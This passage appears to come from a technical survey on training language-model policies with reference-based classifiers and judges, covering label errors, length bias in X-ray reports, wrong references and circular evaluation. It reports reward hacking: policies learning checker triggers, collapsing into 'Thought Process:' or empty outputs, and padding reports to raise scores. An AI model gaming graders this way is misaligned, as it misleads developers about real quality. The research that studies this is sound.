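Averaged over both groups, the classifier accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, as in the first audit set. An audit that reported only the two error rates could not distinguish this classifier from one that makes random errors. A classifier with random errors would label 55% of both long and short outputs true. This one is 20 percentage points more likely to label a long output true than a short one, although long outputs are no better.

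The policy learns from this difference because all the outputs update the same weights. Random errors push the policy towards longer outputs about as often as towards shorter ones. In a set of 10,000 outputs, they would typically leave a gap of about one percentage point between the groups, which shrinks as the set grows. But a gap of 20 points stays at 20 however many labels the developer adds.

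If the developer then labels new outputs from the trained policy, the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 32% by the time 90% of outputs are long.

Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems, using a checker with deliberate errors, in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi base their survey on. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any wrong answer containing the trigger word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, the share ended at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect.

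The drop depended on how much the trigger raised an output's reward and on how often the policy already produced the trigger. The second condition is even stricter for DPO and KTO on a fixed batch, because they can only reinforce what the labelled outputs contain.

Checkers also have weaknesses that nobody planted. One language model judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. After a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Small classifiers may be less vulnerable. In a comparison by Huang, the policy learned to fool a fine-tuned judge that writes out its verdict, but not a classifier that only returns a score.

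Some errors tied to the data are harmless because the policy can't find a pattern in them. Gupta and Joshi include a programming experiment by Zhang (separate from the work on hallucination detectors) in which some incorrect programs passed the unit tests. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. If the policy had learned to exploit the tests, accuracy should have fallen. The incorrect programs probably passed for many unrelated reasons.

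An outdated reference lies between these cases. The classifier labels "Cleveland" true on the question about Ohio's largest city, and training will teach the policy that mistake, but the policy gains nothing by writing "Cleveland" in answer to other questions. The survey finds that errors of this type reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

### X-ray reports that grew longer

The clearest example of a policy learning length from comparisons with references comes from radiology. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models that describe chest X-rays: CheXagent (8 billion parameters) and the newer CheXagent-2 (3 billion). A radiologist's report on each X-ray served as the reference.

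For every case, the model wrote four reports, and an automatic measure scored each against the reference. The researchers did this separately with BERTScore and with GREEN, a language model built to score radiology reports. They labelled the highest-scoring report as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They dropped a case only if all four scores were equal, which happened in 1.6% of CheXagent's cases with GREEN and 0.04% with BERTScore.

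They trained CheXagent on 80,000 cases with five algorithms. Two are DPO and KTO, and the other three work as follows:

- Length-controlled DPO adds a term to the DPO loss that weakens the update when the chosen output is the longer one.
- IPO sets a target for the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, and penalises the policy for overshooting it.
- ORPO needs no frozen starting model. It fine-tunes the policy on the chosen outputs and adds a penalty if the rejected ones are too likely.

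Only KTO uses single labels. These came from splitting the pairs, so a "true" label means that a report beat three others, not that it passed a threshold.

The reports preferred under GREEN were 6.9% longer on average than the rejected ones. Yet when the researchers used GREEN to select each algorithm's settings, the DPO model's reports averaged 140 words, 2.51 times the original average of 56. The KTO model's reports were 1.28 times the original length. Most of the added text repeated findings already in the report.

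To correct for this, the researchers divided the score by the relative length of the report:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(words in report / words in reference, 1).

Under LC-GREEN, a report that scores 0.6 at twice the length of its reference drops to 0.3, while one shorter than its reference keeps its score. The researchers used LC-GREEN to choose among trained models, but they did not relabel the reports and train again because that would have taken too much computation. The training labels still favoured longer reports, so the result shows how much careful model selection can achieve, but not what effect corrected labels would have.

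The table gives CheXagent's results. The gains are relative increases in CheXbert, a separate measure of whether the generated report and the reference agree on 14 labels extracted from each, such as pneumonia or fracture.

| Algorithm | Length, settings chosen by GREEN | Length, settings chosen by LC-GREEN | CheXbert gain, GREEN labels | CheXbert gain, BERTScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.51× | 1.23× | 7.4% | 12.2% |
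| Length-controlled DPO | 2.00× | 0.96× | 0.5% | 10.8% |
| IPO | 1.80× | 1.04× | 3.1% | 12.4% |
| KTO | 1.28× | 1.00× | 7.9% | 14.0% |
| ORPO | 1.13× | 1.13× | 7.7% | 10.9% |

Labels from BERTScore gave better CheXbert results than labels from GREEN with every algorithm, although GREEN is the specialist measure. Hein and colleagues suggest that the policy exploited GREEN's weaknesses more than BERTScore's. GREEN labels did better when the models were scored with GREEN, where KTO gained 31.9% with GREEN labels and 21.9% with BERTScore labels. A developer who evaluated the models only with GREEN would have picked the labels that did worse on CheXbert.

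CheXagent-2, which the researchers trained only with DPO, did not follow the same pattern. Its CheXbert score rose 2.4% with GREEN labels and fell 0.1% with BERTScore labels, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. With BERTScore labels, however, the model's score for detecting pneumonia dropped from 0.28 to 0.07, a large loss that is not visible in the average.

The length gap in the labels also doesn't predict how much longer a policy's reports will become. The reports that GREEN chose for CheXagent-2 were 19.3% longer than the rejected ones, a much wider gap than CheXagent's, but DPO made its reports only 1.30 times longer. CheXagent-2's reports were shorter than the radiologists' before DPO, so some of the added length was probably useful.

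These results come from single training runs, and CheXbert depends on the same references as the labels. In the only human check, one radiologist colour-coded 18 reports on three cases and found fewer errors when the model was trained on GREEN labels than on BERTScore labels. Hein and colleagues say a larger study with radiologists is needed.

### Other ways of training on references

Four further studies train a policy on comparisons with a reference. Li and colleagues used PrefBERT, their small classifier trained on quality ratings, as a reward, and Chang and colleagues used BLEU. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had a language model choose between outputs with a reference in view. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal state,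 with the original text as the reference. Together with CheXalign, they used these training signals:

| Study | Scorer | Training signal | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | GREEN or BERTScore | Pairs, split into single labels for KTO | DPO, KTO and three others |
| Li and colleagues | PrefBERT, BERTScore or ROUGE-L | Continuous reward | GRPO |
| Chang and colleagues | BLEU | Continuous reward | GRPO |
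| Shi and colleagues | Language model with reference, ROUGE or BERTScore | Pairs | DPO |
| Zhao and colleagues | Question answering, matching names and numbers | Pairs | DPO |

None of them applied a threshold to a similarity classifier, so they are evidence about the scores and not about labels cut at τ.

Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. GPT-4 then rated responses to test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated responses to 150 of the test prompts without knowing which model had written each response.

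| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model without references | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

PrefBERT clearly beat the two older measures in GPT-4's ratings, but only narrowly in the human ratings. Its reported human average of 3.36 is also uncertain, because its ratings on the three sets of prompts were all higher, at 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. If the separate ratings are right, PrefBERT's advantage is larger than the table shows.

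The bottom row shows another policy that learned to write longer answers. The reward model gave longer answers higher rewards, and by the 60th training step the policy was writing up to the maximum length. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as those from the policy trained with PrefBERT, but people put them far below the untrained model's. Training with PrefBERT avoided this problem but increased the share of answers that used Markdown formatting from 29% to 81%. The annotators often found the formatted answers easier to read, so the change was not necessarily harmful.

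GPT-4 rated the policy lower after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore than before it. Chang and colleagues got good results with BLEU, which is no more sophisticated. They used BLEU as the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 5,000 prompts where its initial answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a large reward model instead gave 45.9, and random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

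The quality of the references probably explains much of the contrast. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their policy to imitate the references, its rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59. The policy had already been instruction-tuned, and many of the references were casual Reddit answers, so moving closer to them made it worse. The same kind of fine-tuning raised the average for Chang and colleagues' policy from 34.3 to 40.0. That policy had not been instruction-tuned, and the references were better than its own answers. A developer can try fine-tuning on the references before labelling anything. If that makes the policy worse, rewarding similarity to the references is unlikely to help.

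Two members of Chang's team compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained policies. One judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.34 on the pairs where both had a preference. The BLEU-trained policy also did better on two of three tests of factual accuracy and about equally well on the third.

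Training can amplify features that the reward does not favour. After training with BLEU, 27% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers opened with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain it. Chang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning strengthened a habit already latent in the Qwen models. "Certainly" was also one of the triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. If a classifier favours a phrase that the policy is already learning to use, the policy will produce it often enough for the error to affect training.

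Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned each policy on references written by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. The policy then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and a copy of it compared every pair of answers with the reference in view. The best and worst answers became a DPO pair. For comparison, the researchers also made pairs with ROUGE, with BERTScore, with the same judge without a reference, and with ArmoRM, a trained reward model. The table gives the scores on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

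| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

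The reference helped the judge in all four comparisons, and even ROUGE labels improved on fine-tuning alone. But the judge beat both similarity measures throughout even without a reference, so assessing quality directly worked better than measuring similarity to a good answer. The judge was prompted to consider whether an answer follows the instruction and gets its facts right, and to use the reference as a guide, while a similarity classifier only compares the answer with the reference. Language models also scored both benchmarks, so these results contain no human judgements.

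When the references came from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, the Llama policy's AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4. Most of the drop occurred during fine-tuning, before any labels were made. Training on labels from the judge with the reference still produced higher scores than training on labels from the judge without it, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

Zhao and colleagues compared rewards for meaning with a reward for matching words, and found that each reward improved what it measured, but better word matching did not improve understanding. To score meaning, they had a language model answer questions about the original text using only the reconstruction, and had a judge mark the answers. The word-matching reward was an F1 score over names and numbers. After one round of DPO with the word-matching reward alone, F1 rose from 0.232 to 0.242, but accuracy on questions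 about the general meaning slipped from 0.254 to 0.249. With a reward for general meaning, accuracy rose to 0.363 and F1 fell to 0.201.

Their results also show how much of the learning comes from rejected outputs. DPO with a reward that mixed the measures raised accuracy on general meaning to 0.334, while fine-tuning on the chosen outputs alone reached only 0.257. Developers who check only the outputs labelled true therefore miss the labels that may contribute most to the result.

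Repeated rounds of DPO led to the same problem that Hein and colleagues saw in X-ray reports. In one of the larger experiments, four rounds raised the overall score for meaning from 0.389 to 0.624, but the average output grew from 29 to 48 words, and the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

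## Biases inherited from the training data and the references

When a similarity classifier's wrong labels favour some feature of the outputs, training on those labels strengthens that feature. The classifier can favour one kind of output because of the examples developers trained it on. The reference answers can also bias the labels, even if the classifier compares texts perfectly. Developers have to correct the training examples and the references separately, because fixing one does not remove the bias that comes from the other.

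### How a regularity becomes a rule

BEM was trained on short English answers from Wikipedia passages. Nothing in that data resembles a 200-word reply with headings and bullet points, so a developer who uses BEM to label such replies is relying on it to generalise. PEDANTS was trained partly on examples that GPT-4 wrote, so what it learned about typical mistakes comes partly from GPT-4.

Human preference labels can also correlate with length. Chang and colleagues took 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. Always choosing the longer reply matched the users' choices 65.1% of the time. The longer replies may often have been better, but a scorer trained on those votes would learn to favour length either way, because doing so reduces its loss.

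A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the training answers come from two systems. The stronger one writes full sentences and is right 80% of the time, while the weaker one writes fragments and is right 40% of the time. Binary cross-entropy is lowest when each score equals the share of such answers that are good, so the best classifier combines two things: the odds that this kind of answer is right (4 to 1 for sentences, 2 to 3 for fragments) and the evidence from comparing the output with its reference. Multiplying the two gives these scores:

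| Evidence from the comparison | Full sentence | Fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for a match | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Even | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 to 1 against a match | 0.57 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts a full sentence even when the comparison with the reference answer counts against it. This is the right decision on the training data, where 57% of such sentences are good. But suppose a developer then uses the classifier to label the outputs of a policy that always writes full sentences and is right only 40% of the time. Among the outputs that the comparison also counts against, 18% are good, but the classifier still scores them 0.57 and accepts them.

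Training on the labels makes the mismatch worse. The policy learns to write even its wrong answers as sentences, much as the X-ray reports grew longer. The link between sentences and correct answers then weakens, but the classifier's scores still depend on it. Moving the threshold helps only partly, because sentences and fragments now need different corrections.

### Judges tested on newer models

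Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem in *WebGPT* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write answers from the passages it found, then tested it on TruthfulQA. They scored ordinary GPT-3 with the benchmark's automatic judge because it agreed closely with people on that model family's answers. They used human evaluation for WebGPT because its answers lay outside what the judge had been trained on.

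Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, had helped create TruthfulQA and its judge. Nakano and colleagues also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens to suit the benchmark's short format, so length alone can't have been the concern. They gave the mismatch as their reason but didn't estimate how many errors the judge would have made.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They split nine language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and a judge had to pick the correct one. They trained judges from three base models with three methods, using the older group's answers for one set of judges and the newer group's for another.

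A judge does best on the kind of answer it has trained on. All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones. Two other results count against the explanation that the newer answers were harder to judge. Judges trained on newer answers did better on the same newer test than those trained on older answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers were also less accurate on the older answers than on the newer ones, which would be odd if the older answers were easier.

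The judges had between 8 and 24 billion parameters and were given no reference answer, so the size of the drop may be different for a similarity classifier. Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. A reference in the input should help most with this weakness, because a judge without one can partly memorise the solutions to its training questions, while a similarity classifier receives the answer each time. But the classifier still has to assess unfamiliar outputs, and a policy's outputs become less familiar with every round of training.

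Retraining from scratch may not be necessary. When the researchers continued training three judges from older answers on newer ones, two performed nearly as well as judges trained only on newer answers. A developer who already collects human labels each round to check the threshold could also add them to the classifier's training data.

### When the reference is wrong

Up-to-date training data does not correct an error in the reference. Suppose someone miscopied the date of the Great Fire into the dataset as "3 September 1666". A classifier that compares texts perfectly would accept output C ("3 September 1666") and reject output A, which gives the right date in words.

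The number of wrong labels depends on whether the policy makes the same mistakes as the references. Suppose that, for 1,000 outputs, one reference in 20 is wrong, the policy is right 60% of the time, and the classifier makes no mistakes of its own. Of the 50 outputs with a wrong reference, 30 are correct, and the classifier rejects them. If 5 of the 20 incorrect outputs repeat the reference's error, the classifier accepts them. Fewer than 1% of the "true" labels are then wrong, compared with 7% of the "false" ones. But if the policy learned the error from the same source as the reference and repeats it in 40 of the 50 outputs, almost 7% of the "true" labels are wrong, and training on them reinforces a mistake the policy already makes.

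A judge's training might allow it to detect a false reference. In Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference experiment, GPT-4o became much less accurate when the reference was false, but overall accuracy does not show which answers it accepted. The table gives the acceptance rates of four of the 13 judges on the science questions, where each false reference was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset.

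| Judge | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 76.0% | 92.7% |

A judge that followed its instructions would accept 0% of the true answers and 100% of the false ones, and GPT-5 comes close. GPT-4o neglects the reference, but its own knowledge does not lead it to accept the true answer either. It rejects nearly everything, so if it labelled preference data, it would mark almost every output for that prompt "undesirable". Qwen-2.5-72B accepts most true answers but also almost half of the false ones, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking accepts most answers of both kinds.

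Random replacements make strange references. In one example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is the actor Bing Russell. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, and then rejected an answer that matched the reference.

Real errors in datasets are more believable, and Lee and colleagues also tested plausible false references written by GPT-5. On the science questions, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the false answers that matched these references, and each of the other 12 judges accepted more than 75%. So even judges that can answer a question correctly tend to follow a reference with a plausible error.

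With random replacements, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to use information from its training.

The experiment did not test a classifier as small as BEM. Its smallest judges had 4 billion parameters, about 36 times as many. A small classifier would probably follow a wrong reference, because the judges followed the reference more closely on facts that change quickly, which they had presumably learned less firmly, and an encoder of BEM's size stores far fewer facts than any of them.

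There are two reasons to doubt this. Larger judges were not consistently worse than smaller ones at following the reference, so the trend may not extend down to BEM. And the references in a classifier's training data are mostly correct, so few of the labels cover cases where the reference is wrong. A developer can find out whether a particular classifier follows the reference by swapping some references and rescoring the same outputs.

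If small classifiers follow the reference, their errors are at least easier to trace than GPT-4o's. Correcting a prompt's reference and rescoring the outputs would fix every label for that prompt.

### One style among many

A correct reference can also distort labels through its wording. Token F1 ranks C above A partly because the reference "2 September 1666" is a fragment with a numeral. Adding a second reference, "The fire began on the second of September 1666", and keeping the higher of each output's two scores raises A from 0.31 to 0.84 and leaves C at 0.67, so the correct answer ranks first. But the new wording can also raise the scores of wrong answers. "The fire broke out on the third of September, 1666" scores 0.74, more than the correct output D, which remains at 0.50.

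Chang and colleagues measured the effect of extra references on their 889 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. They had several language models write references, scored both replies in each pair with BLEU, and checked whether the user had preferred the higher-scoring one. With five references, this was the case 74.2% of the time, compared with a little over 72% for the best single references. BLEU counts a word sequence as matched if it occurs in any reference, and compares the reply's length with the closest reference length. Each added reference therefore makes a reply less likely to lose points only because of its wording.

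Agreement depended more on which model wrote the references than on how many references there were. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement on their own, while those from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, less than always choosing the longer reply.

A strong model can also write poor references for this purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave only 69.5% agreement with users, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the replies, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference writers, the correlation between this gap in length and agreement with users was −0.78. A long reference contains many word sequences that neither reply has, which makes it harder for BLEU to tell the replies apart.

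References that agree better with people do not guarantee a better policy. Chang's team trained policies on references from different models and found a correlation of only 0.34 between a model's agreement with users and the score of the resulting policy. With about five models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Training with five references at once beat training with references from most of the single models, which is slightly better evidence that variety helps.

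### What editing the references achieves

Model-written references are common because they are cheap. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3 to write 60,000 of them. They also tested whether human editing improves such references, using 319 hard comparisons in which the worse answer has an attractive tone or format but departs from the instruction. GPT-4o chose the better answer 86.8% of the time with references it had written itself, and 88.4% of the time after a person edited some of them.

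The gain amounts to about five comparisons and came from editing only 23 of the 319 references. The researchers picked these at random from the cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits could correct its verdicts but had almost no chance of making a right one wrong. Editing all 319 might have done some harm as well as good. The editor, one of the researchers, saw the instructions but not the competing answers, so the edits at least could not have been tailored to the preferred answer.

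The results for other judges are more convincing, because the researchers had not chosen the 23 cases based on those judges' mistakes. With the same edited references, GPT-4.1 improved from 86.7% to 88.6%, Qwen-2.5-72B from 79.9% to 81.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 82.8% to 84.6%. Changing 7% of the references produced these gains of almost two points, so a developer with little time for editing could start with the references where the classifier and a human reader disagree.

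Adding references helped the language-model judges less than it helped BLEU. Averaged over 11 judges, accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with a majority vote over judgements made with three different references, and 82.3% with five. Language models can recognise the same answer in other words, so they gain less from another wording. A trained similarity classifier presumably gains less from extra references than BLEU does, but more than these judges do.

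Weak references made little difference on four of the datasets, where Llama-3.1-70B judged 83.2% of comparisons correctly without a reference, 83.4% with references from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. But Llama can disregard a poor reference and assess the answers directly, whereas a similarity classifier only measures how closely they match the reference, so weak references would probably reduce its accuracy more.

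References also raised the average agreement between pairs of the 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. The judges' accuracy rose too, so much of the extra agreement was on correct verdicts. But a misleading reference can mislead all the judges at once, and a developer who takes agreement as a sign of reliable labels would not notice.

### One model's answers as the standard

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer each prompt and treated its answer as a proxy for human preferences. They used an off-the-shelf sentence encoder to compute the cosine similarity between each candidate response and GPT-4o's answer. They called this similarity the alignment score and used it to choose which preference data to train on and to find labels that might be wrong.

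The alignment score, which measures closeness to a reference answer, can catch obvious mistakes when a question has one short answer and the reference is good. One prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and demands a short answer. GPT-4 had earlier rated four responses to it, giving 2.75 to the correct one, "LaVern Baker", and 3.25 to one that answered "Cher" and then went on to an unrelated question about a poem. The alignment score ranked these two correctly, giving 1.0 to "LaVern Baker" and 0.22 to the other.

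The standard is weaker on open-ended prompts. The researchers compared the score with human choices on about 5,200 pairs of responses, and it favoured the response people preferred in 68% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In almost a third of the pairs, people preferred the response that was further from GPT-4o's answer.

The researchers took the pairs in which the higher-scoring answer was not the one people chose, and trained one policy on the human choices and another on the scores. The policy trained on the scores did better on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, winning 31.9% of comparisons against 28.1% for the other. They concluded that the score remains a reliable signal despite the disagreements. But GPT-4o was also the judge on MT-Bench, and if it favours answers written in its own style, that alone could explain the result. Human evaluation would have been a fairer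 test, and the researchers list its absence as a limitation.

### How the two biases combine

If one model wrote all the references, they share a style, and an output in that style looks like a match for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, if the reference is "The Great Fire of London began on 2 September 1666.", the same sentence with "3 September" has a token F1 of 0.90, while the correct output A scores 0.60. A trained classifier should separate the dates better than token F1 does. But in its training data, outputs that overlap more with the reference are usually more likely to be equivalent to it, so the classifier will have learned to give overlap some weight. It may therefore be most likely to accept wrong answers written in the references' style and to reject right answers written in other styles.

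No experiment has tested this directly on a similarity classifier, but Shi and colleagues did compare two ways of using a reference. One prompt told the judge to treat the reference as a guide to facts and quality. The other told it to choose the output that was closer to the reference in meaning and style, which resembles the task of a similarity classifier. They averaged accuracy over five datasets, with references written by GPT-4o:

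| Judge | No reference | Reference as a guide | Closest match to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 smaller models | 73.7% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% | 84.6% |

Matching outputs to the reference helped the smaller models, which had less knowledge than the writer of the references, but using the reference as a guide helped them more. Matching made GPT-4o less accurate than it was with no reference. Its own references can't have added much to its knowledge, and the instruction to match them probably led it to reject good answers that were written differently.

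The two biases together can make the classifier accept an answer that it would reject with either bias alone. For example, the classifier that learned to favour full sentences might be given a wrong answer written as a full sentence. The content alone might give odds of 5 to 1 against a match, while sharing the reference's style might double the odds in the answer's favour.

| Biases at work | Odds of a match | Score |
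|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 5 | 0.17 |
| Shared style only | 2 to 5 | 0.29 |
| Training data only | 4 to 5 | 0.44 |
| Both | 8 to 5 | 0.62 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the answer passes only in the last row. References in several styles would remove the doubling, and training examples in which sentences and fragments are correct equally often would remove the factor of 4. Either change alone would make this answer fail, but an answer with weaker evidence against it, say 3 to 1, would fail only after the developer corrected the training data.

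## The circularity argument and its premises

A classifier that favours the style of its references labels some wrong outputs as correct, and training on those labels makes such outputs more common. If the developer then tests the trained policy with the same classifier, these mistakes count as successes. The evaluation is circular because the evidence that training worked depends on the scorer, data or references that produced the training labels.

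### Bias, over-optimisation and contamination

Circularity often appears alongside bias, over-optimisation or test-set contamination, but each of the four can occur alone.

A scorer is biased if its errors favour some feature of the outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Nobody trained a model on these rankings, so the bias could not have distorted a training result. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persists when judges mark answers against a rubric, though it is weaker in some comparisons between equally capable models. Valjakka and colleagues allowed for this bias by flagging the cases in which a model judged its own answers, and did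 not base their main conclusions on those cases.

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a score after quality has stopped rising. Li and colleagues compared PrefBERT with a reward model, and a policy trained with that reward model wrote 710-word answers that people rated well below the untrained model's. The raters had no connection with the reward model, so their evaluation was not circular, and it exposed the over-optimisation.

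Test-set contamination means that the training data contain the test questions or their answers. A policy that has memorised "2 September 1666" gets the fire question right, and a historian would rightly mark the answer correct, but the test result still overstates how well the policy would do on new questions.

Circularity can occur without any of these. In the first audit set, the classifier accepted 62 of 100 outputs, and 54 of the 62 were good. Suppose its errors are unrelated to style, length or any other feature. If a developer releases only the accepted outputs and then scores them with the same classifier, 100% will pass, although only 87% are good. Filtering does raise the share of good outputs from 60% to 87%, but the score overstates that improvement by 13 percentage points.

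Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, distinguish evaluator bias, in which a judge prefers outputs from its own model family, from a "framework confound", in which the training and evaluation signals overlap. The overlap is a fault in the experiment's design, so replacing a biased judge with a fairer one does not remove it if the new judge also does both the labelling and the evaluation.

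### The argument in four steps

1. The labels depend on the classifier and the references.
2. Training makes the policy produce more of what the classifier labels true.
3. The evaluation uses the same classifier, or one that shares its training data or its references.
4. Therefore a higher score after training does not by itself show that the outputs are better.

The circularity argument is about whether a rise in the score is evidence of better outputs, and the outputs may well be better even if it isn't. A rise is evidence of improvement only if it is more likely when quality has improved than when it hasn't. Training on the classifier's labels tends to make a rise likely in both cases.

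Let q be the share of outputs that are good. Then

share labelled true = q × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − q) × false acceptance rate.

Suppose that training leaves quality unchanged but raises the false acceptance rate:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 50% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 50% |
| Labelled true | 50% | 70% |
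| Share of these that are good | 90% | 64% |

Of 1,000 outputs, 500 are good both before and after training, and the classifier accepts 450 of them each time. It accepts 50 of the 500 bad outputs before training and 250 afterwards. The score rises by 20 points, entirely because the classifier accepts more bad outputs.

The false acceptance rate can change even though the classifier stays the same. For example, a classifier might accept every wrong answer written as a full date, like "3 September 1666", and reject every other wrong answer. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that are full dates. If training teaches the policy to guess a full date when it doesn't know the answer, where before it would write "In 1668", this share can grow from 10% to 50% without the policy learning any history. Testing on new prompts doesn't avoid this, since the policy will guess full dates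 there too.

The same score of 70% is compatible with very different levels of quality. With the false rejection rate fixed at 10%, solving the equation for q gives:

| False acceptance rate after training | Good outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |

Quality has risen from 50% to 75% if the error rates have not changed, but it has fallen by a third if the false acceptance rate has reached 60%. The developer cannot tell from the score which of these has happened.

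### Do the premises hold?

The labels depend on the classifier by design. This would be harmless if the classifier were always right, so the circularity argument also requires that the score reflect something besides quality. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, give an example with cosine similarity. They examined many models' answers to the same open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor involving time. A language model sorted the answers by their main idea, using only the text. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% had a cosine above 0.8, a threshold an earlier study used as a sign of convergence.

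Two answers can therefore get a high similarity score partly because they answer the same prompt, and every output shares a prompt with its reference. Schaeffer and colleagues also grouped the answers by clustering their vectors, which put the figure at 32%. Those clusters come from the same vectors as the similarity scores, so they treated the text-only labels as a check. The two figures cover different numbers of prompts, 15 and 50, and the gap between them does not measure circularity.

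The claim that training raises the classifier's own score is sometimes false. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) provides a case close to the procedure described here. The researchers trained three language models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, law and medicine. A small entailment classifier estimated the probability that an explanation implies the correct option, which served as the reference answer. A second model, the verifier, rated the explanation's quality. The researchers combined the two scores, used them to make pairs of better and worse explanations, and trained on the pairs with DPO. They then reported results from the same entailment classifier.

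The entailment score rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, in one case more than sixfold. It fell in the other four. The results on one set of biology questions show how weak the link can be:

| Model | Scores used to make the pairs | Entailment before DPO | Entailment after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Verifier only | 0.056 | 0.297 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Both | 0.056 | 0.321 |
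| Qwen3-8B | Entailment only | 0.196 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verifier only | 0.196 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B | Both | 0.196 | 0.182 |

Training Qwen3 on the entailment score alone lowered that score. Training LLaMA-2 on pairs made without the entailment classifier produced about nine tenths of the gain in entailment score, so using the classifier for both labels and evaluation can't be the main reason for the gain. The gain may still be partly an artefact of length. After DPO, LLaMA-2 took a third as long to produce an explanation, which suggests its explanations were much shorter, and an entailment classifier may more readily accept a short text that states the answer.

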